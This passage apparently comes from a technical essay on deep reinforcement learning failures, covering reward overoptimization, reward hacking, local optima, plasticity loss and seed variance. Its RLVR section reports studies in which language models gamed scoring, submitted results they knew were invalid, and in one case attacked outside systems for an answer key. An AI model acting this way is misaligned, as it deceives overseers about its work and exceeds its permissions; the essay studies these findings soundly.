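where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The curve returns to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out, and beyond that point the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy had about the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

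The gold model was not a person, so the experiment shows how a learned reward drifts away from its source, but not how well that source reflects what people want. The drift also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

Performance improves slowly with more data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), it grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, letting the policy move further brings no gain. If the law held that far, doubling the improvement obtained from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons (1,000⁴).

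### Reward code written by language models

A reward model is a network that is hard to read or edit. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards as ordinary code. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a short task description, then writes 16 candidate rewards. PPO trains a policy on each candidate that runs, and a success measure supplied with the task scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best reward and a summary of how each of its terms and the success measure changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. Each run has five rounds, and five independent runs produce 400 candidates per task.

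Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the designers of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka's did at least as well on all nine tasks of one benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks of another. Together these make 24 of 29 tasks, the 83% for which *Eureka* became known. The paper's summary describes Eureka as outperforming the experts on all 24. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

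The human rewards had an advantage in the comparison because the PPO settings had been chosen to suit them. Eureka also had an advantage, since its search picked rewards by the same success measure that decided the comparison. Removing the summary of the separate reward terms lowered the average score on the nine tasks by 28.6%.

Eureka automates trial and error but keeps some of its drawbacks. It tests every candidate reward with one PPO implementation and fixed settings, so the overfitting that Booth and colleagues measured could affect its rewards too. People still have to supply the task description, the simulator and the success measure. On the two-handed tasks, this measure was a sparse reward, which Eureka turned into one an agent could learn from.

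The success measure can itself be wrong. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and of the policy trained with Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with the revised reward, which ran a little slower but had a steadier and safer gait.

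Later systems have mostly improved the search, though the three described here still need someone to define success. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores possible rewards as a branching tree and gets better results from smaller language models, but it needs just as many rounds of training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short stages, because rewards written for a whole task tend to become complicated and often require human feedback or extensive search. Earlier systems gave the language model feedback on training without identifying which incentive had caused a failure, so *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) also measures which actions the reward favours.

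### Rewards from automatic checks

In RLVR, the checking program compares a language model's mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs unit tests on its code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this kind of training with the recent progress of reasoning models. These rewards need no shaping terms and no human to label each answer. They can still be exploited, because a program that passes its tests may fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

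*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how this can let the reward rise while the model gets worse at the task. The average reward is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but pass. If training changes these shares from 50% and 5% to 40% and 30%, the reward rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

The best-known measurements come from METR, which tests how well AI models carry out long technical tasks by themselves. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examined OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on two sets of tasks. In 0.7% of runs on HCAST, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task. It did this more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, or because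 the tasks are harder. METR checked suspicious runs by hand but thinks it may have missed many cases.

The boat in CoastRunners was given no information that it was supposed to finish a race. METR argues that this explanation doesn't apply to o3. After o3 had produced a plan to exploit the scoring, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling the model not to cheat barely helped on the task where METR tried it. Even when the prompt presented the work as research with real consequences, o3 produced plans to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts. People who did METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

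These were tests after training, so o3 received no reward for its scores. METR infers that the model picked up the habit from similar tasks in training, though METR could not observe that training. Other experiments support the inference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and to R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained further with reinforcement learning. The rates of reward hacking were 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review. The benchmark paper calls the difference strong evidence of a link, while the review considers it only suggestive because it comes from a single family of models.

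*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) changed the automatic check used as the reward. Its tasks ask a model to find a general rule from examples, such as a rule for which trains go east. Models trained on automatic checks often gave answers that fitted the given examples but contained no rule, while models without such training did not. In controlled training runs, checking answers only against the given examples led to this shortcut, and also requiring them to hold for an equivalent version of the problem eliminated it. These runs are better evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished models, which can differ in many other ways.

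Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments from real training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated security tests it also attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which the model it started from never did. It behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader. Because the team chose the environments for their flaws, the experiment shows that training on such environments can produce this behavior, but not how often ordinary training does. Qi and colleagues write that the industry "lacks a general solution to this problem".

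Newer tests have found higher rates, but they count different things. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents engaged in reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Since every task contained a shortcut, the 57.1% figure does not estimate how often agents exploit checks in everyday work.

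Studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system. For a database, the visible tests checked each kind of query separately, while hidden tests combined several in one query. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. This gap was smaller for stronger models, but it grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

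The disagreement probably comes from the definitions. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between results on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking, even when an agent tries honestly but fails to make the parts work together. Weaker models make more of these mistakes. Such a mistake cannot produce a pass on *ImpossibleBench*. The distinction matters less to the software's user, because in both cases the tests pass and the program doesn't work.

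### How far better checks can go

Some of these failures are ordinary bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the checking program on many generated inputs before training, to find wrong answers that it accepts. The stricter check for rules about trains also fixed such a bug. METR prefers fixing the scoring to penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it exploiting the flaws, because the penalty may teach the model to exploit them in ways the monitor misses.

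A flawed reward is harder to repair when no exact check exists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another language model as the judge, marking answers against a list of criteria. One judge agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of its decisions, and a stronger one on 92%. With the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the models exploited marking errors less, but throughout training it still counted some criteria as newly met when the panel did not.

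Even a figure like 92% overstates how accurate a judge will be during training, because it was measured on answers from a model that had not yet trained against it. Training favours whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers, so the answers that most need checking are missing from the sample used to measure its accuracy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks for robots, makes this point about the field's usual measurements.

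Part of the complaint about reward design was therefore about the tools of the time. Popov and colleagues had to choose the constants in their brick-stacking reward by hand. A reward model learns its constants from comparisons, and a language model can find them by search. Either can give an agent more to learn from than an expert's formula. But the reward can still differ from what the designer intended, because a set of tests or a person's impression of a two-second clip can be a poor guide to the aim. Better tools can narrow this gap but have not removed it. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that it matters more the harder a policy trains against such a measure, which makes it a limit of the method.

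## Policies that settled into poor behaviour

Irpan considered poor local optima much more common than reward hacking. He blamed them on a bad balance between exploration (trying actions the policy does not currently favour, to find better ones) and exploitation (repeating what has worked so far). In his view, an agent that explores too much collects junk data and learns nothing, while one that exploits too much will "burn in" behaviour that is far from the best.

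### The upside-down cheetah and the spinning arm

Irpan's favourite example was a HalfCheetah that had learned to move forwards on its back. It was trained with NAF (normalized advantage function), an algorithm that, like DDPG, learns a value for each action.

Irpan's "best guess" was that the agent, while acting at random, found that falling forwards earned more reward than standing still, and learned to do it every time. It then discovered that one strong push produced a backflip, which earned slightly more, and learned to do that every time too. This left it on its back, where learning to push itself along was probably easier than learning to get up and run. The explanation is plausible, but Irpan inferred it from the final behaviour and gave no measurements from the run.

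The other example was a Reacher arm that never stopped spinning. The network's random starting weights produced extreme outputs, so the arm pushed its joints almost as hard as it could. Once the arm is spinning fast, it needs several braking actions in a row before it can reach for the target. A single random braking action hardly slows it and earns nothing, so training does little to reinforce that action. Irpan noted that the agent could have escaped this behaviour, but in this run it didn't.

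### Returns that hid a failure

Henderson and colleagues measured similar failures on two other bodies. In Hopper, an agent gets a small bonus for every step it stays upright, so standing for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. Their DDPG agents learned to do this and averaged 1,632, against 2,965 for TRPO. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, and on an unstable body the noise often causes a fall, so most attempts to move earn less than standing still.

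Swimmer is a chain of three sticks that has to swim through a liquid. Henderson and colleagues found that it could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without really swimming. PPO averaged 107 on this task, with a 95% confidence interval of 101 to 118. Such a narrow interval would normally suggest a reliable algorithm. The learning curve rises as the agent gets better at flailing, so a reader who sees only the curve would think training had worked. Henderson and colleagues therefore advised researchers to publish videos of their agents as well as returns.

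Practitioners called the flailing a local optimum, but *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues, 2022) traced poor results on the Swimmer task to discounting. Deep RL agents usually scored around 100 or less on the task, while simple search methods easily passed 300. The search methods compared whole episodes by their total reward. The deep RL algorithms discounted later rewards, commonly with γ = 0.99, which reduces a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode to 0.004% of its original value. If the swimmer moves at a steady speed, the first 100 steps provide 63% of the discounted return.

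Swimmer's reward is its speed, measured at the "neck", the joint nearest the front. Throwing the tail forwards gives the neck a burst of speed but leaves the body stuck. With γ = 0.99, that burst is worth more than swimming steadily for the whole episode. The agents had therefore found the best behaviour for the discounted objective they were given, but researchers judged them by the undiscounted total. With γ = 0.9999, four standard algorithms, including TRPO, scored above 300, although two were somewhat unstable. Moving the speed sensor to the head also removes the problem.

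Franceschetti and colleagues did not rerun the 2017 agents, but they describe a similar posture and similar scores. The failure on Swimmer probably came from a badly chosen setting, not from a trap in the learning process. For at least five years, many papers had used that failure as evidence that deep RL gets stuck where other methods do not.

### How a policy gets stuck

Real traps exist too. Consider a simple corridor in which the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Reaching the goal takes ten correct moves and earns a reward of 1. A wrong first move earns 0.1 and ends the episode, while any later mistake ends it with no reward.

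An agent that acts at random makes ten correct moves in a row about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts, but it collects the small reward of 0.1 in about half of its attempts. After 1,000 attempts it has collected the small reward about 500 times, and there is a 38% chance that it has never reached the goal. Entering the corridor is worth 1/512 on average, or about 0.002, because the nine remaining moves are still random. The small reward is worth about fifty times as much, so training correctly makes the agent more likely to take it. Entering the corridor becomes the better choice only if the agent gets each of the nine later moves right more than 77% of the time. Like the agent that walked out of the room, it stops entering the corridor before it has had enough practice at those moves.

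As the policy commits to the small reward, it also learns more slowly. A policy for discrete actions usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities. With two actions, the probability of the first is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where θ is the difference between the scores. If the actions earn $r_1$ and $r_2$ on average, the policy earns $J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$, and

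$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives the general form of this update as an action's probability times its advantage. The update is therefore small for an action the policy rarely takes, because its probability is low, and for one it takes nearly every time, because its advantage is close to zero.

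Suppose the corridor agent takes the small reward 99% of the time. Even if it had already learned the other nine moves, it would learn to enter the corridor about 25 times more slowly than an agent that chose evenly between the two. If it hasn't learned them, it enters the corridor in one attempt out of 100 and then reaches the goal by luck in one of every 512 entries, which makes one success in 51,200 attempts.

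With two actions, the gradient points towards the better one, but with three the policy can first move towards the wrong one. Mei and Osband give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, where the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The second-best action's advantage is slightly smaller than the best action's, but the policy tries it five times as often, so its score rises more than four times as fast. The policy settles on the second-best action and takes over 7,000 updates to leave it.

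That calculation uses exact gradients, as if the agent knew the average reward of every action, so a lack of information cannot explain the delay. Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to rare actions that turn out well and less to rare actions that turn out badly. This greatly shortens the escape in their example, and they prove that it leads to the best policy when each state has its own scores. They also show that the method can still get stuck when states share the weights of a network, as in deep RL, although it recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient in a test with a small network.

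*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that when an agent uses shared weights to learn several things and its policy determines its data, it can pass through a series of plateaus, learning one thing at a time even where learning several at once would be better.

### Helping the agent find the goal

One remedy is an exploration bonus, extra reward for doing something new, which might mean reaching a state the agent has rarely visited or one whose outcome it predicts badly. In the corridor, such a bonus would reward each step further in. Irpan pointed out that many of these ideas date from the 1980s or earlier and that, as far as he knew, none worked consistently in every environment. A related bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, which stops $p$ from getting too close to 1. But as Mei and Osband note, this changes the objective, so training no longer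 favours exactly the best policy for the task.

Another remedy is to start from a policy that can already do part of the task. AlphaGo learned first by supervised learning and then by reinforcement learning, an approach Irpan recommended. If demonstrations taught the corridor agent to choose correctly 90% of the time at each step, it would reach the goal in 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰), giving it plenty of successes to learn from. RLVR benefits in the same way, because it starts from a language model that can already solve some of the problems. Popov and colleagues instead started their robot arm partway through a successful stacking movement. These methods all require a person or program that can already do part of the task.

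Training can also begin with easier versions of the task. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses with hurdles, gaps, walls and rough ground. A program generated a new course for every episode. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with small extra terms such as a penalty for effort, and the researchers did not adjust it for each obstacle. The two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms.

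Heess and colleagues explained that variety helped because their method requires the walker to clear an obstacle by chance now and then, which almost never happens if every hurdle is very tall. The walker can clear low hurdles, and what it learns from them helps with taller ones. To test this, they trained one walker on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller and another on courses that mixed low and high hurdles at random. The first walker improved faster. Agents trained on hurdles also tended to be more robust to changes in friction, slope or body strength than agents trained on flat ground. Each comparison used representative policies, so the results show a trend but not how much it varies between runs.

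Variety did not eliminate local optima. The humanoid, which has 28 degrees of freedom, often got stuck in gaits that Heess and colleagues called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". With identical settings, its results differed significantly from seed to seed, and in some runs it learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. The method also took a lot of computation, which Irpan put at 6,400 CPU hours, assuming that each of the 64 "workers" was one processor.

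### Shortcuts in Atari games

Most agents of the period trained on only one version of their task. An agent trained this way can settle on a policy that scores very well but depends on an incidental feature of the environment. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested for this by altering Atari games that agents had already learned, overwriting values in the game's memory as it ran.

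In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball. Earlier work had found that agents use that paddle's position to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make the game no harder, but agents that relied on the opponent's paddle played worse. They also stopped the cars in Freeway, which made crossing the road trivial, and removed the dangerous monkeys from Kangaroo.

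About 130 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The most robust of the ordinary deep RL agents, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents lost even more.

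Poor image processing explains only part of this. Agents given a description of the objects on screen instead of the pixels coped well with colour changes, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed.

Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 altered games partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often agents learn shortcuts. On a wider set covering 17 games, every type of agent still lost a significant part of its score, though IMPALA's average stayed above expert human players'. The study is good evidence that an agent with a high score may be relying on a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about the best agents of 2026, because most of the algorithms it tested were several years old.

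More exploration of ordinary Pong would probably not have helped. The opponent's paddle and the ball are nearly always at the same height, so the agent earns about the same reward by watching either one. It needs games in which the two are often at different heights. Heess and colleagues built that kind of variety into their courses.

### Networks that stopped learning

According to Irpan, a behaviour becomes fixed because the agent stops collecting experience of anything else. Later experiments showed that an agent can also fail to learn from the experience it needs even when it has it.

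Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged body to run. They used SAC (soft actor-critic), a later algorithm that, like DDPG, reuses stored experience. In one experiment, the agent collected 100 steps of experience and updated its networks on them 100,000 times before training continued as usual. It never recovered, even after nearly a million new steps. The researchers called this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

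In a more realistic experiment, an agent trained with nine updates per step also performed poorly. But a new agent with random weights, given all the experience that agent had collected, quickly approached the best possible performance. The data was good enough to learn from, so the problem was in the old agent's networks.

The remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights regularly while keeping the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset, then usually recovered within a few thousand steps. On simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's average score from 501 to 656, although the confidence intervals overlapped. On 26 Atari games, they raised another algorithm's score from 38% to 48% of the human level, and the intervals did not overlap. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and did little on tasks the agent already learned reliably, such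 as making a simulated cheetah run.

In one run on a sparse-reward task, the agent reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes but learned nothing from them. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy. Nikishin and colleagues concluded that resets had fixed a problem of "optimization rather than exploration", though from the returns alone it would have looked like a failure to explore.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggested that the primacy bias might be one form of a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem with PPO on a simulated four-legged ant. The ant's average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.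 Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever activated.

The same thing happened to image classifiers that had to learn thousands of tasks in a row, so the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning is especially exposed to it, because the data keeps changing as the policy's behaviour changes. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that each round of training starts from the weights left by the previous round, although the objective has since changed.

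Dohare and colleagues found two repairs that largely worked. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and continual backpropagation keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. Continual backpropagation did best on the ant when combined with a slight L2 penalty.

This slow collapse probably explains few of the failures reported in 2017. Henderson and colleagues trained their agents for 2 million steps, and the ant was still improving at that point. The primacy bias is a better candidate because it harms agents early in training. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) also found that SAC agents lost most of their plasticity early.

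### Where the two causes overlap

Researchers still disagree about why plasticity is lost. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. Bordne and Biedenkapp report that Hussing and colleagues (2024) attribute the primacy bias to value estimates that grow out of control early on, rather than to overfitting. Bordne and Biedenkapp found some support for this when they added noise to SAC agents' observations on three tasks, with five seeds per setting. Resets helped on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest, and in the most difficult noisy settings the runaway value estimates became the main cause of failure.

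Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that much of what looked like a network fault on the ant came from exploration. For continuous actions such as joint forces, PPO's network outputs an average action, and the policy adds random noise of size σ, which usually shrinks during training as the policy settles on a behaviour. A softmax policy's gradients get smaller as it commits, but Grieco and colleagues proved that here, under mild conditions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the objective at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth of its starting value, the gradients become about ten times larger and the curvature about a hundred times larger, so a learning rate that was safe at the start makes the updates overshoot.

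They repeated Dohare and colleagues' experiment on an ant whose floor friction changes every 2 million steps, this time recording σ over 100 seeds. The repairs that prevented the collapse also kept σ from shrinking as far. So they ran ordinary PPO, with no repair to its network, but made σ follow the same course as in the runs with L2 regularisation, and it did about as well as those runs. Lowering the learning rate as σ shrank also prevented the collapse, but the ant stopped exploring and could no longer adapt, so it got stuck at a return slightly above 2,000, while the other methods reached about 4,000.

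Grieco and colleagues also locked one joint of a robot arm that had already learned to reach for targets. In simulation, resetting σ to its starting value let the policy solve the altered task within 100 rounds of training. Policies trained without the reset did much worse, and tests on a real arm gave similar results. This is strong evidence that reduced exploration contributes to the problem in PPO with continuous actions. Reduced exploration can't explain why image classifiers lost plasticity, since they do not explore.

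Engineers can tell the two causes apart, at least for algorithms that store their experience, by training a fresh network on the old agent's data, as Nikishin and colleagues did. If the new network learns, the problem was in the old network, and engineers can repair it with resets, regularisation or better control of the noise. If the new network also fails, the data may not contain the necessary information. Irpan's essay reports no such test for the upside-down cheetah, so its burned-in behaviour could have had either cause.

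A corridor agent that has never reached the goal would fail this test with any network. Without the 0.1, its reward would be as sparse as the one from which the brick-stacking arm learned nothing. Random play needs twice as many attempts for each extra move, which comes to about a million for twenty moves. A better network can learn more from the first success, but it cannot make that success come sooner if the agent has only the task reward to guide its search. Bonuses, demonstrations and easier versions of the task all provide other guidance.

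## Why identical runs gave different results

The same code with the same settings often worked in one run and failed in the next, with only the random seed changed. This made it harder for designers to tell whether something was wrong than if the agent had failed every time.

### Correct code that failed

One of Irpan's first projects at Google Brain was to write his own version of NAF, the algorithm behind the upside-down cheetah. He expected it to take two or three weeks, because he had some experience with deep RL and NAF's first author was an intern in the same lab. It took six weeks because of several bugs.

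Irpan's test was Pendulum, which he called the simplest continuous control task in OpenAI's Gym collection. The agent observes three numbers and outputs one, the torque it applies to balance a pendulum upright. The reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical, so a learning agent should rarely get stuck. After fixing all the bugs, he ran the program ten times with different random seeds. Seven runs worked and three didn't, and he wrote that a 30% failure rate "counts as working."

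Irpan found something similar in a plot from a 2016 paper on exploration by Houthooft and colleagues, who had run TRPO with ten seeds on a version of HalfCheetah with a sparser reward. The lower quartile was close to zero, so about a quarter of the runs were failing. Irpan still thought the plot made a good case for the paper's method.

Karpathy wrote in a Hacker News comment that even a well-tuned agent produces a bad policy 30% of the time, "just because". It had recently taken him about six weeks to write a policy gradient program that worked half the time on a range of problems, even though he had a GPU cluster and experienced friends to ask.

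The fourth case comes from Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. Late in the project, when everything seemed to work, Rahtz tried to write final tests and could not get the agent to train in the simplest environment, where it only had to move a dot to the centre of a square. Rahtz then ran three more copies of a job that had succeeded earlier, and one of them succeeded.

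These similar rates come from very small samples. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Rahtz's three copies leave an even wider range, and Karpathy was only giving an impression. The cases are good evidence that correct code often failed, even on very easy tasks, but they are too limited to give a precise failure rate.

The seed could also change what an agent learned. Irpan described an experiment in which Lanctot and colleagues trained five pairs of agents to play laser tag, each pair with a different seed. Agents from the same pair moved towards each other and fired. When the first player from one pair met the second player from another, they stopped doing this, because each had adapted to the opponent it trained with.

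### Bug or bad luck

When Irpan's reinforcement learning code did no better than chance, he couldn't tell whether he had a bug, bad settings or bad luck. He would have been very confident that his supervised learning code contained a bug if it had failed that way 30% of the time.

If correct code succeeds in one run out of three, as Rahtz's did, a programmer who gives up after three failures will throw away correct code about 30% of the time, since the chance of three failures in a row is (2/3)³. It takes eight runs to bring that risk below 5%.

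A failed run is weak evidence of a bug when correct code also fails often. If there is an even chance at the start that the code has a bug that prevents all learning, and bug-free code fails about two runs in three, one failed run raises the probability of a bug from 50% to only 60%, and three failures raise it to 77%. For an image classifier that trains properly 99 times out of 100 when its code is correct, a single failure would raise it to 99%.

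A successful run can also mislead. Rahtz had trusted the settings for the dot because they had worked once. A programmer might also see a run fail, change a line, and see the next run succeed. Even if the change made no difference, a failure followed by a success would happen 22% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to repeat every run, but that is expensive. Rahtz estimated that training one agent to play Pong took about ten hours and cost about $5, so testing an idea with three seeds cost $15, and eight seeds would have cost $40. Rahtz also advised anyone who needed reinforcement learning as one part of a larger system not to write the algorithm themselves, because if the system failed, they could not be sure whether the fault was in the algorithm or the rest of the system.

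### Ten runs in two groups

Islam and colleagues at McGill noticed that several well-known codebases included a tool for finding the best random seed. They tested whether changing the seeds alone could make an algorithm look significantly better or worse in a published comparison.

Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the best settings they had found, divided the runs at random into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed clearly. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups come from the same distribution. On Hopper, the same procedure gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, which is not significant. Henderson and colleagues report the same HalfCheetah experiment.

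The experiment by Henderson and colleagues shows that two averages of five runs can look convincingly different when there is no underlying difference. All ten runs used the same code and settings and were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups came from one distribution and the test result was a false positive. Henderson and colleagues' conclusion that the variance between runs was enough to "create statistically different distributions just from varying random seeds" therefore can't be literally right.

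The p-value also overstates how rare the split was. Ten runs can form two groups of five in only 126 ways, so the most lopsided split, with the five best runs on one side, has a probability of 1 in 126 by chance. That is about 0.008, five times the reported 0.0016. Islam and colleagues describe their figures as averages of t-tests over all of training. The points on a learning curve are not independent, because a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next, and this probably made the evidence look stronger than it was.

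The practical warning still holds despite the criticism. Suppose an algorithm scores 1,000 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the rest. If a researcher compares five runs with another five of the same algorithm, the two averages will differ by at least 400 points in about three comparisons out of ten. A researcher who had changed a line of code between the two groups might well publish that difference as an effect of the change.

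### Searching for the cause

Irpan theorized that early luck compounds during training. This luck may come from the random initial weights and the first random actions.

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested this idea and several others using DrQ-v2, a strong descendant of DDPG that controls simulated bodies from camera images. From a standard set of tasks, they picked the five where its results varied most relative to its average score, and trained it with 40 seeds on each.

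On the Walker task, most runs learned to walk and ended with similar scores. Several had made no progress halfway through training, and most of those never did. The mean return was 769 and the standard deviation 350, close to the 768 and 384 that would result if four runs in five scored 960 and the fifth scored nothing. Most of the variation therefore came from a minority of runs that failed completely.

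Bjorck and colleagues tested whether a run's starting point affected its result. For each task, they prepared ten starting points, each with a set of initial weights and some experience collected by random actions. They launched two runs from each starting point and let everything else vary independently. If some starting points were better than others, the two runs that shared one should have tended to do well or badly together. The correlation between their results was close to zero on every task. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect, but a correlation should have appeared if the starting point largely decided the outcome.

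They also tested whether only a nearly perfect policy could earn any reward on these tasks. They replaced a growing share of trained policies' actions with random ones, and the reward fell gradually, which suggests that a mediocre policy still gets useful feedback.

Another possibility was that an untrained network could not yet extract useful information from the images. It would then be unable to learn sensible behaviour, and so would not get the images it needed to improve its vision. Bjorck and colleagues tested this by giving new runs the image-processing layers of a run that was already doing well. The average standard deviation over the five tasks fell only from 181 to 174, and on Walker it rose to 429.

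### Saturated outputs

The explanation that held up was in the last step of the policy network. A joint can only push so hard, so the agent has to keep each action between −1 and 1. It does this with the function tanh, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards −1 or 1. If $z$ is the network's raw output and ε is random noise for exploration, the action is

$$a = \tanh(z) + \epsilon$$

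Like DDPG, the agent improves its policy by following the slope of the estimated value $Q$. For a single action, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta Q = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 z\big)\,\nabla_\theta z$$

The middle factor is the slope of tanh. It is 1 when $z$ is 0 and 0.42 when $z$ is 1, but it drops to 0.01 when $z$ is 3 and 0.0002 when $z$ is 5. A network with large raw outputs therefore pushes every joint at close to full force and receives almost no gradient to correct this.

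Bjorck and colleagues found that in the failed Walker runs, the average action size stayed near 1 throughout training and the policy's gradients stayed near zero. The successful runs had the same problem at first but escaped it and then improved steadily.

In the Walker runs, DrQ-v2 adds its noise after the tanh, so the body still tries varied forces. The value network can learn which forces are better, but very little of what it learns reaches the policy. Exploration therefore doesn't explain these runs, although Irpan blamed it for the failure of his spinning Reacher arm, which had also started with extreme outputs.

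The repair takes a few lines of code. Let $h$ be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer and $L$ the weights that turn it into the raw outputs. Bjorck and colleagues divided $h$ by its own length:

$$z = L\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The vector that $L$ multiplies now always has length 1, so no output can be larger than the length of the corresponding row of $L$, however large the numbers in $h$ become.

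In a test with ten seeds, making this change in the policy network alone cut Walker's standard deviation from 350 to 8. A penalty on large raw outputs, with a weight of only one millionth, cut it to 15. That weight was enough because the ordinary gradient was almost zero where the outputs were saturated. These results are much better evidence than the plots of failed runs because they come from removing the suspected cause.

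Other popular stabilisers did not help on Walker. Capping the size of the gradients, or raising the learning rate gradually at the start, left its standard deviation above 420. Both are meant to prevent updates that are too large, but these runs were failing because their updates were too small. Low variation can also mean that an agent fails every time. Spectral normalisation reduced the average variation over the five tasks, but it also lowered the average return from 405 to 279.

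Bjorck and colleagues then combined normalisation in both the policy and value networks with the penalty and some extra training of the image-processing layers at the start. They ran this combination with 40 seeds on each task.

| Task | Mean return, original | Mean return, combined | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 769 | 964 | 350 | 6 |
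| Finger, turn (hard) | 279 | 654 | 221 | 183 |
| Reacher (hard) | 678 | 893 | 167 | 120 |
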